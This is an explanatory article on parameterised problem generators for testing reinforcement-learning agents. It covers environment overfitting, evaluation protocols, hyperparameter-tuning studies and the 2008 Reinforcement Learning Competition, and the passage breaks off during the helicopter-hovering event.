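# Parameterised problem generators for testing the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents

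## What is a parameterised problem generator?

A parameterised problem generator is a program that produces many related tasks for a reinforcement-learning agent by varying chosen properties of a simulated world, such as the wind around a helicopter, the friction of a floor or the layout of a maze. Researchers use these generators to test whether an agent copes with a range of conditions or only with the task its designers tuned it on. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) stated the idea in simple formal terms, after first using it in an international competition they helped organise in 2008.

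### Agent, environment and reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward, then chooses an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the learning algorithm improves the policy with experience. Whiteson and colleagues define "algorithm" strictly, so that the same method with two different learning rates counts as two algorithms.

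A standard exercise in the field, usually called CartPole, illustrates this. A pole is hinged on top of a cart that runs along a track, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity (*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, 2023). It earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays upright. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole leans too far, the cart strays too far from the centre, or time runs out. *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the limits as 12 degrees for the pole and 2.4 units for the cart. The time limit is 100, 200 or 500 steps, depending on who set up the task.

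The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five components, M = (S, A, R, T, p):

- S is the set of states. For the cart and pole, a state is one combination of the four numbers.
- A is the set of actions, here left and right.
- R is the reward function, here 1 for each step with the pole upright.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the cart and pole, T is simply the laws of motion.
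- p is the distribution of starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The return of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode, though many definitions give later rewards slightly less weight. Learning is the search for a policy with a high return.

T depends on quantities that the symbol doesn't show. To calculate where the pole will be a moment from now, the simulator uses the force of the agent's push and the pole's length and weight. In the ordinary version of the task these are constants in the code, so an agent that trains there never experiences any other values.

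### From one task to a distribution of tasks

Turning those constants into inputs makes the single task a family of tasks. Whiteson and colleagues call this family a generalized domain and define it as a pair, G = ⟨Θ, P⟩, where Θ is a possibly infinite set of tasks and P is a probability distribution over that set. Each member θ is an environment instance, which completely fixes the dynamics and rewards of one task. A property that the tester can set is an environment parameter. Θ may be as broad as every finite MDP or as narrow as one helicopter in different winds. P should reflect the target distribution, which describes the environments in which the agent is supposed to do well and how likely each one is.

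Packer, Gao and colleagues built a cart-and-pole generator with three parameters for *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The table lists each parameter's default value and range, and the last column gives an invented example of values the generator might draw.

| Parameter | Default | Range | One draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push force | 10 | 5 to 15 | 13.2 |
| Pole length | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.31 |
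| Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.42 |

Before each episode, the generator samples each of the three numbers independently and uniformly from its range and puts them into the equations of motion. The draw in the last column gives a short, heavy pole and a strong push on the cart. Each draw changes only T, not the actions or the reward, and so produces a new MDP.

An agent's score on a generator is its average score over instances that come from P. If S(x, θ) is the score of agent x on instance θ, the quantity of interest is

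J(x) = E_{θ∼P} [ S(x, θ) ],

where E stands for the expected value. Nobody can run an agent on infinitely many poles, so in practice the tester draws n instances and takes the mean, (1/n) · [S(x, θ₁) + … + S(x, θₙ)].

This number depends on P as much as on Θ. Suppose an agent balances every pole longer than 0.35 for the full 200 steps and drops shorter ones after 50. If P spreads lengths evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, a fifth of the poles are short and the agent averages 170 steps. If P makes half of them short, the same agent averages 125.

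Later papers mostly describe the same kind of object under another name, the contextual Markov decision process. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines it as a function that maps each context c to an MDP M(c), with the same states and actions throughout. The paper's motivating example is websites whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. Its definition doesn't specify how the context is chosen, whether at random or by an adversary, so it corresponds to Θ without P. The version now common adds the distribution. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes a context distribution p(c), requires c to stay constant within an episode, and scores a policy by its expected return over contexts drawn from p(c). This is the formula for J with a policy in place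 of the agent. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, 2026) still uses this vocabulary and treats pole length as the context, but it lets the length change mid-episode during training and keeps it constant only in testing.

### Training ranges and test ranges

A generator can supply both training and test instances, and can draw them from different ranges. Packer and colleagues gave each of their tasks three versions. The deterministic version keeps the default parameters. The random version draws from ranges around the defaults, like those in the table. The extreme version draws each parameter from one of two intervals, just below and just above the random range. For example, the pendulum's length is between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5 in the extreme version. With three parameters, as for the cart and pole, the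 extreme values form 2³ = 8 boxes, one at each corner of the box of random-version values.

Testing inside the range of training values is interpolation, and testing outside it is extrapolation. The tester chooses how far outside to go. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that trained on poles between 0.45 and 0.55 long and then had to balance poles of up to 6.8. Mráz and Biedenkapp tested poles within their training range, as well as shorter and longer ones. They chose length because very short and very long poles are both hard, in different ways, whereas with gravity or push force usually only one extreme is hard.

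Interpolation and extrapolation are relative to the training range, so the terms are easy to misread when comparing papers. A pole of length 1 counts as extrapolation in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the training lengths stop at 0.55. The same length is in the middle of the range in *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, where lengths run from 0.5 to 1.5 metres.

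With several parameters there is also a case in between. An agent might train with every push force on the default pole and with every pole length at the default force, but never with a weak push and a long pole together. Kirk and colleagues call a test on such a pair combinatorial interpolation. It is harder than plain interpolation because the agent has not seen in training how the two parameters act together.

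### Testing a learner and testing a policy

So far "the agent's score on an instance" has been left vague, and the same generator can support two quite different tests.

The 2009 proposal concerned learning. In an online adaptation test, the evaluator draws an instance and lets the agent learn on it, usually over many episodes. The agent may drop the short, heavy pole dozens of times before it learns to balance it, and these failures count because the score is the total reward over the whole run. The evaluator then draws a new instance and starts an independent run. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues gave the example of a helicopter that must hover in a wind of unknown velocity, which differs in every trial. The designer may practise on any number of winds but can't know the wind in the next trial, so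 the agent has to work it out while flying.

Most later benchmarks use a zero-shot test instead. The agent first trains on a set of training instances within a fixed budget of experience. Learning then stops, and the evaluator runs the finished policy on new instances. Kirk and colleagues formalise the goal as maximising expected return within a single episode on the test contexts. Mistakes made during training don't affect the score. An algorithm that learns to balance a new pole in ten attempts therefore gets no credit for its speed, and a slower one may score higher if it eventually produces a robust policy.

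Kirk and colleagues defend the zero-shot test on practical grounds. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a large neural network as the policy, often needs too much experience and makes too many dangerous mistakes to learn from scratch in the real world. A fixed policy is also easier to audit, because each update would require a new audit.

The two tests are not sharply separated, because a policy with a memory can adjust to an instance while its weights stay frozen. A recurrent network, for instance, carries information from one step to the next. Kirk and colleagues allow this adjustment only within a single episode. Packer and colleagues went a little further with RL², an algorithm whose network keeps its memory between episodes. They gave it two episodes on each instance and scored the second.

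### When the agent cannot see the parameter

Memory matters because the cart-and-pole agent's observation includes positions, angles and velocities but not the pole's length or mass. Two instances can therefore look identical at a given moment yet respond differently to the same push.

Irpan and Song (2019) explain in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that if the same observation calls for different actions under low and high gravity, a policy that depends only on the current observation cannot be optimal in both. For example, suppose two instances are equally likely, and the same observation calls for "left" in the first and "right" in the second, with a reward of 1 for the correct choice and 0 otherwise. A policy that goes left with probability q earns q on average in the first instance and 1 − q in the second, so its overall average is one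 half for any q. An optimal policy that also received the instance as input would earn 1.

Each instance taken alone is an MDP, but across the generator as a whole the agent faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. The hidden part is θ, which the generator draws from P at the start and then keeps fixed. Hallak and colleagues accepted that the problem can be written this way but thought the formulation clumsy, because the enlarged state space splits into separate pieces, one per context, with no path between them.

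The two main remedies are for the tester to add θ to the observation or for the designer to give the policy its own history, from which it can infer θ. For example, the same push moves a heavy pole and a light one differently, so a few steps of recorded pushes and movements may be enough to tell them apart. The designer can also use neither remedy and accept a robust policy, which performs tolerably for every value of θ but may not be ideal for any of them.

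How much hiding the parameter lowers an agent's score depends on the task. Whiteson and colleagues asserted that, degenerate cases aside, "no fixed policy will perform well across many settings in Θ". This is too strong for the cart and pole. Packer and colleagues trained standard algorithms on the ranges in the table, and one of them produced memoryless policies that balanced the pole in every test episode from those same ranges. This is probably because the score is capped. An episode stops at 200 steps, so a policy can control every pole imperfectly and still get the maximum score, which makes many different policies equally optimal.

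Showing the parameter does not always help either. *Contextualize Me* (2022), the paper behind a library of such generators called CARL, compared training the same agent with the varied parameter hidden and with it added to the observation. Mráz and Biedenkapp ran the same comparison on CARL tasks. With pole length constant in each training episode, their cart-and-pole policies averaged 429 when they saw the length and 410 when they did not, a small difference compared with the spread between runs. On a two-legged walker with an off-centre load, policies that saw the load's position did worse, scoring 31 against 92 for those that did not. Mráz and Biedenkapp suspect that the policies that saw the position overfitted to the three positions used in training. Irpan and Song's argument guarantees that a better policy exists once θ is visible, but training may not find it.

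### Parameters and random seeds

Simulators also make random choices, and a seed is a number that fixes those choices so that anyone can repeat them. Running an agent on many seeds is common. This differs from testing it on many environments, although the two can look alike. For the cart and pole, a new seed might slightly change the pole's starting tilt, but the pole's length and mass and the push force stay the same.

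Irpan and Song make the difference precise. If only the starting state of an MDP is random and each seed is treated as a separate environment, the optimal policy for the original MDP is also optimal for every seed, so the conflict between low and high gravity cannot arise. Testing on new seeds will expose an agent that has memorised a sequence of moves for a few particular starts, but the tester has to vary the pole's length to expose one that balances a half-metre pole from any start and fails with a longer one.

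In procedurally generated games, an algorithm lays out the levels. In Procgen, a suite of such games from OpenAI, the seed determines the entire level and so serves as θ. The standard test trains a policy on 200 seeds and evaluates it on the full distribution. But level 41 does not lie between levels 40 and 42 in any useful sense, so interpolation and extrapolation have no meaning, and a tester can vary little besides the number of training seeds. Kirk and colleagues call this black-box generation and contrast it with controllable environments, whose parameters have names and values.

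Many generators mix the two. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), describes procedurally generated levels through their "free parameters", such as the placement of walls or the positions of monsters. Assigning values to these parameters gives one concrete environment. His MiniHack, a toolkit based on the dungeon game NetHack, lets a researcher set some of them by hand and randomise the rest.

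## Why test on many environments instead of one?

In the 2000s, researchers often evaluated a reinforcement-learning algorithm by running it many times on one familiar simulated task and averaging the reward. Whiteson and colleagues objected that this average mixes what the agent learned during the test with what its designer already knew about the task. A single task gives no way to separate the two. If each trial uses an environment that the designer could not have predicted, much of the designer's knowledge stops being useful, and the score depends more on the agent's learning.

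### How the designer's knowledge gets into the agent

Whiteson and colleagues (2011) describe an evaluation as an interaction between a designer, who builds the agent, and an evaluator, who runs it in a series of independent trials and reports a score. They assume that the designer is self-interested and wants the highest score, even from an agent that would do badly elsewhere. They assume this even though they think bias towards the test is usually unintentional. If a test gives even a self-interested designer no way to benefit from overspecialising, an honest designer doesn't have to worry about unconscious bias either.

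Suppose the test is a single public simulator. The designer chooses how to represent states, what initial values to use, how fast the agent learns and how much it explores, and can try each choice as often as they like. They might run 200 combinations and publish the learning curve of the best one. The agent then appears to start with no knowledge of the task, even though its settings were chosen using 200 earlier experiments on that task. The curve doesn't show how much effort those experiments took or how badly the settings might do on a slightly different task.

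Whiteson and colleagues use the term environment overfitting for when a designer customises a learning algorithm so closely to the test environment that it performs poorly in other environments it was meant for. They distinguish this from data overfitting in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. In data overfitting, the learned function fits its examples too closely and fails on new ones from the same source, so researchers keep some examples back for testing. The limited supply of examples in supervised learning also protects against environment overfitting, because the designer can't be sure what process produced them. A simulator that produces unlimited data removes this protection.

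They considered data overfitting a minor issue in reinforcement learning, since an evaluator with a simulator can generate fresh data for every test. That is reasonable for an agent that learns during the test, but less so for a zero-shot test, where a frozen policy may have memorised a limited set of training levels.

The idea came from outside reinforcement learning. Falkenauer (1998) concluded in *On method overfitting* that concentrating on one set of benchmark problems easily leads to publications of limited general use. He was responding to a paper by Ian Gent, apparently *Heuristic Solution of Open Bin Packing Problems* (1998). Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few containers as possible. Gent (1999) replied in *A Response to "On method overfitting"* that if special-purpose methods can overfit benchmarks, so can general ones. This is a good reason not to trust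 a method merely because its inventors call it general.

Whiteson and colleagues borrowed Falkenauer's term in 2009 and argued that the problem is more harmful in reinforcement learning than elsewhere. A supervised method that suits only one dataset may still be useful, because finding new settings for another dataset takes only computer time. An online learner has to earn reward while it learns, so it must explore an unknown environment efficiently. If the designer has already done the exploring, the test doesn't measure how well the learner explores. Refitting the algorithm to a new task, such as flying a real helicopter, then means performing badly on that task while trying poor settings.

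### The Mountain Car argument

Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to get out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the agent must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each time step, so the best policy is the one that gets the car out fastest. After years of research, that policy is common knowledge.

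Whiteson and colleagues imagine a "learning algorithm" that plays this policy from the first episode and never changes it. No algorithm that actually learns can beat it, because a learner needs some episodes to discover what the designer built into this one. By the usual standard it is an excellent reinforcement-learning method, yet it can't learn and would fail at almost any other task.

Nobody would publish the impostor, but milder versions of it are hard to spot. In an invented example, the best policy needs 100 steps per episode. A genuine learner needs 400 steps in each of its first 50 episodes and 100 in each of the next 450, so it averages 130 steps, while the impostor averages 100. The designer then tunes the learner's starting values on Mountain Car until each of the first 50 episodes takes 250 steps. The learner's average falls to 115, which closes half the gap to the impostor.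 A reader would take this for a better learning algorithm, although the designer has only built part of the solution into the starting values.

Whiteson and colleagues accept that some results from single environments are informative. Researchers still publish Mountain Car experiments with evidence of real learning, and these results are informative if the designers ignored what they knew about the task. But even a careful designer may use that knowledge without noticing, and nobody else can check whether this happened.

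With a generator, the evaluator could vary the car's engine, the slope of the hill or the way the agent receives its observations, and the memorised policy would no longer suit every instance. But the variation has to be large enough to require different behaviour. On the cart-and-pole ranges that Packer and colleagues used, one fixed policy balanced every pole, so an agent that had only memorised a policy could have passed that test too.

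### Fitting and overfitting

Specialisation is often good engineering. A helicopter controller, for example, doesn't need to play backgammon. Whiteson and colleagues therefore distinguish fitting, which by their definitions is always desirable, from overfitting, which never is. Fitting means customising an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it, while overfitting means customising it to the test at the expense of the target distribution.

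Whether an agent fits its target or overfits its test depends on the target distribution. Suppose a hovering controller works only in light winds and is tested only in light winds. The controller fits its target if its owner will fly it only in those conditions, but it overfits the test if the owner also wants to fly it in storms. Its score is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires specifying the target distribution, which a single-environment test never requires.

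They add that a target distribution for reinforcement learning typically contains more than one environment. An agent learns in order to reduce its uncertainty about the environment. If only one environment is possible and the designer knows it, there is nothing left to learn, and the designer could calculate a policy with a planning method such as dynamic programming. This is true even if the environment involves chance. Once someone knows that a coin is fair, seeing more tosses won't help them predict the next one.

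This is a good account of why an agent should learn during a test, but it leaves out another use of reinforcement learning, which is to compute a good policy for one known environment. The rules of backgammon are fully known, but the game has far too many positions for exact planning, so researchers used reinforcement learning to produce a master-level player in the 1990s. A researcher whose target is a single environment of this kind can test on it without overfitting.

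### Open, secret and meta-generalized tests

In 2009 Whiteson and colleagues saw no harm in designers knowing the distribution of environments, since the designers still could not predict the next one. If agents neared the highest possible score, researchers could enlarge the set of environments and continue testing.

By 2011, Whiteson and colleagues had found that testing on many generated environments does not fully prevent overfitting. An evaluator who wants a helicopter to hover in real weather has only limited information about typical winds, so the generator's distribution only approximates the real one. A designer who knows this approximation exactly can build an agent that does well on it but badly in the true target distribution. Whiteson and colleagues call this uncertainty overfitting and describe three protocols that handle it differently.

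In the open protocol, the generator is public, and the designer may practise on it without limit before the evaluator draws new instances for the test. The designer therefore benefits from specialising in the generator, but not in any one instance.

Under the secret protocol, the designer receives only a fixed set of sample environments, and the evaluator tests on different ones from the same hidden distribution. The designer has to prepare for every distribution that could plausibly have produced the samples. Nobody needs to write the distribution down if somebody can collect enough examples, as with photographs for an image classifier. But a trusted third party has to run the tests and keep the secret. This is feasible in a one-off event, such as a reinforcement-learning competition. It is much harder if a researcher wants to compare a new agent with one from five years earlier, because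 the environments must stay hidden for the whole period.

The meta-generalized protocol doesn't require secrecy, so the evaluator publishes a distribution over generators, written H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩, where Γ is a set of generators and τ gives the probability of each. A test consists of several meta-trials. At the start of each one, the evaluator draws a generator from Γ, and the agent then faces a series of environments from that generator. The spread of Γ reflects the evaluator's uncertainty about the true target.

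| Protocol | What the designer can use | Protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Unlimited instances from a public generator | Data and environment overfitting | An agent may fit a generator that differs from the true target |
| Secret | A fixed set of sample environments | Data, environment and uncertainty overfitting | A third party must keep the distribution hidden |
| Meta-generalized | Unlimited generators from a public distribution | Data, environment and uncertainty overfitting | The evaluator must formalise H and run many trials |

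H differs from one large generator because the environments within a meta-trial are related. Suppose Γ contains a stormy generator, in which 90% of trials have strong wind, and a calm one, in which 10% do, and that τ makes them equally likely. If the two were merged into a single generator, each trial would have strong wind with probability 0.5, regardless of earlier trials. In a meta-trial, one trial with strong wind raises the probability that the generator is the stormy one from 0.5 to 0.9, so the next trial has strong wind with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that remembers earlier trials can use this to learn about the distribution as well as each environment.

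Testing on many generators multiplies the number of trials. If a reliable score on one generator takes 100 trials, 50 meta-trials of that length take 5,000. Whiteson and colleagues concede that this number could be prohibitive in many settings and that the secret protocol may then be more practical. The protection is also limited because designers may fit H as closely as they like. If the true winds resemble no generator in Γ, the same problem recurs at the level of generators.

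### The tile-coding experiment

Whiteson and colleagues wanted to show that testing on many environments can reveal something that testing on one can't. They needed a kind of adaptability that is useless on a single known task, so they chose the ability to discover the range of the observations.

Their agents used Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action. They stored the estimates by tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the possible observations. Each grid cell, or tile, holds a weight, and the estimate for a state is the sum of the weights of the tiles it falls in. A simple implementation needs the range of each variable to be set in advance. If the grid is too wide, most tiles lie where the agent never goes, and states that need different actions end up in the same tile. With 32 tiles covering −100 to 100, each is 6.25 wide,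 so a variable that only moves between −1 and 1 touches one or two of them.

The range-adaptive version begins without this information and spreads a fixed number of tiles over the values it has seen so far. When a value falls outside that range, the agent stretches the grid and transfers its learned weights, so it loses some detail but doesn't have to start again. Each new tile gets the average weight of the old tiles whose centres fall inside it. For example, if the range doubles and two old tiles with weights of −20 and −30 have their centres in the same new tile, the new weight is −25.

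The test used three familiar tasks. Besides Mountain Car, there was Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part arm by driving only the middle joint, and Puddle World, in which it crosses a flat area to a goal while avoiding puddles. Whiteson and colleagues turned each into a generator by varying three things independently:

- **Noise.** At every step, a random disturbance between −N and N altered the effect of the agent's action. The generator drew N uniformly between 0 and 0.5 for each environment.
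- **Observations.** A random series of functions scaled, shifted, inverted or bent the numbers that the agent received. Each function was reversible, so no information disappeared, but the ranges differed dramatically between environments.
- **Starting state.** With equal probability, an environment had either the same starting conditions in every episode or random ones.

The experiment compared three families of agents. Family A was range-adaptive and received no information about ranges. Family B, the baseline, had a fixed grid wide enough for every environment in the experiment. Family C, called the cheater, also had a fixed grid but received the true ranges of each environment it was in.

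Each family had 3,024 configurations, covering every combination of seven learning rates, nine values of λ (which controls how far back in time the agent spreads credit for a reward), four numbers of grids, four numbers of tiles per dimension and three grid layouts. For each generator, every configuration ran for one 70,000-step trial in each of 25 tuning environments, for a total of 75,600 tuning trials per family. The configuration with the highest average reward per completed episode then ran for one trial in each of 100 new test environments.

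The adaptive agent beat the baseline on all three generators, and the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. It also roughly matched the cheater. Comparing the agents environment by environment instead of by average reward led to the same conclusions.

The adaptive method clearly beats the baseline, but the evidence that it matches the cheater, which has prior knowledge of the ranges, is weaker. Whiteson and colleagues say they aimed to show that the adaptive method is not inferior to the cheater. But they report only that they couldn't confidently tell the two apart, and a test can fail to find a difference that exists. The plots also use a logarithmic scale, which makes a moderate gap look small.

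They acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that the setup is artificial. The distribution reflects no real-world uncertainty, and they designed it to favour the adaptive approach. The size of the win is therefore weak evidence of how useful range adaptation is in practice. If the observation ranges had differed less, the baseline's grid would have fitted each environment better and the gap would have shrunk.

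The experiment still supports the point about methodology, which follows almost directly from how the families are defined. If the generator produces only one environment, the narrowest grid that covers every environment is the grid with the true ranges, so families B and C are identical. An agent that can at best match C then can't beat B, and range adaptation would look like a needless complication, because it is useful only when the designer can't know the range in advance.

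### How much of a score comes from tuning

The 2011 experiment didn't measure how much environment overfitting inflates ordinary published results. More recent studies come closer to measuring this, but they use sets of different tasks instead of generators, so they don't test whether generators reduce the problem.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, give a direct formula. Hyperparameters are the settings that a designer chooses before learning begins, such as the learning rate. Let Γ(e, h) be an algorithm's score with settings h in environment e, rescaled so that environments are comparable (this Γ has nothing to do with the set of generators above). The sensitivity of the algorithm is

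Φ = average over e of [ max over h of Γ(e, h) ] − max over h of [ average over e of Γ(e, h) ].

The first term is the average score when the designer may choose new settings for each environment. The second is the best average score that any single choice of settings achieves across all of them. Suppose one choice scores 1.0 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2, and another scores 0.4 and 1.0. Tuning separately for each environment gives an average of 1.0, while the better single choice averages 0.7, so Φ is 0.3. If a paper reported the 1.0, 0.3 of that score would come from tuning for each environment.

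Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO, a widely used algorithm, and to variants that rescale some of its internal quantities, which some researchers had promoted as a way to make tuning easier. They did more than 4.3 million training runs on five simulated walking and swimming robots, with 625 combinations of settings for each variant. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, raised both the score and the sensitivity, so a benchmark table of separately tuned scores would have shown only the improvement. In two of the three, the sensitivity rose by more than the score.

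Tuning can also hide failure. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues compared four algorithms on six small tasks, including the three from the tile-coding experiment. With separate settings for each task, a deep Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of actions with a neural network, looked reliable. With the same settings on every task, it did worse than random actions on two of the six. Separate tuning hid this weakness, though it did not change the ranking of the four algorithms. Patterson and colleagues credit the 2009 proposal and complain that researchers who moved on to larger suites have gone back to tuning for each environment and selecting which tasks to report.

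Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, estimated how much of the benefit of tuning carries over to new environments. They studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and scaled scores so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that produced the recordings. In 25 held-out environments, a software library's default settings scored 0.47, settings derived from other environments scored 0.70, and full tuning on the target environment scored 0.93. About half of the gain therefore carried over from other environments, and the other half required access to the target environment. These agents don't explore, so the proportions may differ for the online learners that Whiteson and colleagues had in mind.

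Omi and colleagues also measured how the choice of tasks affects which algorithm wins. In random subsets of 10 datasets from a suite of 57, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first 24.7% of the time. With 20 datasets, the figure was 15.5%. By searching through 8,000 random subsets, they found small ones that put three different algorithms first. Testing on many tasks does not by itself stop a researcher from picking favourable ones, but having an evaluator draw the test instances from a distribution that everyone agreed on beforehand does.

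Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, warns that research aimed at high performance risks overfitting academic benchmarks, which makes it harder to transfer techniques to new problems. Castro recommends continuing to use familiar benchmarks, such as Atari games, but studying how agents learn on them instead of only reporting how well they play.

### Is generality the wrong aim?

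Some researchers think others in the field already care too much about generality. Lane and Smart (2005) argue that Markov decision processes and their partially observable version are "so general as to be nearly useless" in many practical cases. They call their paper, *Why (PO)MDPs Lose for Spatial Tasks and What to Do About It*, deliberately inflammatory.

Lane and Smart give the example of driving across a city. A driver knows that nearby places take little time to reach, that no car can jump across town, and that a two-lane road in Chicago works like one in St. Louis. A Markov decision process has no natural way to represent this knowledge. Any state might lead to any other, and the agent has to learn each state's transitions separately, so it spends much of its experience ruling out worlds that the designer knew were impossible. Lane and Smart would rather divide reinforcement learning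 into special cases, such as navigation or games with turns, and build methods that exploit the structure of each. They compare using the general framework for everything to writing all software in assembly language, though they accept that the framework has merit and has produced important successes.

The No Free Lunch theorems, associated with David Wolpert, seem to support tailoring an algorithm to one environment. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average. For example, when all sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, past coin tosses carry no information about the next one, so every prediction rule is right half the time on average. A rule can do better on some sequences only by doing worse on others. Whiteson and colleagues accept that where the theorems apply, customising an algorithm to a particular setting may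 be the only option.

They reply that testing on many environments doesn't require testing on all of them. The evaluator chooses the environments and their probabilities, and it is appropriate for an algorithm to specialise in that set. The coin-toss result requires every sequence to be equally likely, whereas a generator of helicopter tasks with different winds covers a tiny, highly structured part of all possible environments, and a good algorithm can exploit that structure.

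In 2009, Whiteson and colleagues described two ways to use generators. Researchers who want an off-the-shelf method can work from the top down, with a generator that covers very different tasks. Those who agree with Lane and Smart's call for special cases can work from the bottom up, starting with a narrow case and widening it as far as their methods allow. The 2011 paper ends by quoting that call with approval and expresses the hope that generators will lead to more specialised methods.

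This answers the objection that testing on many environments rewards vague, all-purpose algorithms. It only partly answers the objection about representation, because each instance is still a Markov decision process, which doesn't record distances between places. But a program that generates road networks can be written so that a car never moves more than a short distance in one step. Under the open protocol, a designer can read that program and build the speed limit into the agent, which would count as fitting.

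## What happened when competitions used hidden environments?

The organisers of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition used the secret protocol, giving entrants some sample environments and ranking the agents on others that nobody outside the organising team had seen. *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) states that evaluations in earlier competitions had not systematically encouraged robust methods. The helicopter event is the most informative because a team that entered it in 2008 and 2009 later repeated the tests on many more environments and could check how much the official results had depended on luck.

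### The events and what the organisers hid

Entrants received the training software on 1 November 2007 and had to submit results by 1 July 2008, according to the announcement, *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2007). The competition ended with a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Helsinki. The workshop programme (ICML, 2008) lists six events: Mountain Car, Tetris, helicopter hovering, Keepaway (a robot-soccer task of keeping the ball), a real-time strategy game, and Polyathlon, which tested one agent on several different tasks.

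Entrants could practise on the training environments as much as they liked. They then used separate proving environments to earn a place on a leaderboard. A third set, the testing environments, determined the final ranking. An entrant who kept adjusting an agent to climb the leaderboard might overfit the proving environments, but this would not help in the final test.

After the event, Tanner (2008) announced in *First Dump of the Secret Code*, a thread on the competition's mailing list, that the organisers had released the previously hidden scripts that generated the proving and testing environments, along with all the parameter values. For Tetris, the organisers had used environments 0 to 9 for proving and 50 to 59 for testing. An agent played five million steps in each, and its score was its total reward over all ten. The agent could see the size of the board but not the probabilities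 of the different pieces.

Tetris entrants could win in the hidden environments without writing agents that learned during the test. The winners, Thiery and Scherrer, describe their program in *Building Controllers for Tetris* (2009). It rates each possible placement of a piece by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of holes in the pile. For the competition they added a feature that encourages a varied surface, so that any piece can land without making a hole. They had tuned the weights of their original program with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples sets of weights and concentrates on the best ones. The second- and third-placed entrants used the same method, and Thiery and Scherrer think their own choice of features was decisive.

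Another entrant, Sarjant (2008), blamed the unlimited computing time. An agent could compute for hours before each move, and Sarjant worried that this allowed "nearly-fixed policy agents". Tanner replied that the organisers had anticipated this and conceded that their version of Tetris didn't require conventional reinforcement learning. Hiding the piece probabilities stopped entrants from tuning to one known game, but a program that placed pieces sensibly in general could still do well without learning much about the particular game.

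The organisers also changed how Tetris was scored. The usual score is the number of lines completed before the game ends, and its standard deviation is about as large as its average. Thiery and Scherrer calculate that the average of N games therefore has a 95% margin of error of roughly 2/√N, which is 20% for 100 games and 63% for ten. The competition instead scored agents on their total reward over a fixed number of steps, and an agent that lost a game started again with an empty board. This made the scores much less variable. In the helicopter event, by contrast, the penalty for one failure could outweigh everything else in the competition.

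### Hovering in an unknown wind

The helicopter event used a simulator based on recorded flights of a real model helicopter, the XCell Tempest. The agent had to hover as close as possible to a fixed point for ten simulated minutes. Ten times a second, it received nine numbers describing the helicopter's state and set four controls, so an episode contained 6,000 decisions. The reward at each step was

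R = −(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₉²),

where each s is the difference between one of the nine numbers and its target value. A perfect hover scored zero, and doubling an error quadrupled its cost.

The helicopter crashed if it drifted more than 20 metres from the target, moved faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, tilted more than 30 degrees or spun too fast. A crash ended the episode, and the agent received the worst possible reward for every remaining step. Crashing at the very start brought a total penalty of about 10 million points, compared with about 216 for a reasonably good episode in the 2009 version.

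In 2008, the generator had two parameters, the wind velocities along two horizontal axes. It drew each uniformly from −5 to 5 metres per second, and the wind stayed constant for the whole test run. The organisers released ten training environments but didn't say how they had produced them. Fifteen test runs of 1,000 episodes each decided the result. Each run used a newly drawn wind and every episode counted towards the score, so the competition tested online adaptation.

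The winning team used neuroevolution, which searches for a good neural network by trying many variants and building new ones from the best. The search needed tens of thousands of episodes, and many of the candidates crashed, so the team couldn't run it during a test of 1,000 episodes. They ran it beforehand on the ten training environments and evolved a separate policy for each.

These policies had to work in winds for which they had not evolved, so the team took the best policy of each of two network types from each environment and flew it for ten episodes in all ten environments. Networks with a single layer of connections often crashed in unfamiliar winds. Networks with several layers, which human experts had arranged for helicopter control, never crashed in any of the ten winds, but their average losses across all ten environments were about ten times as large as in the wind for which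 each had evolved.

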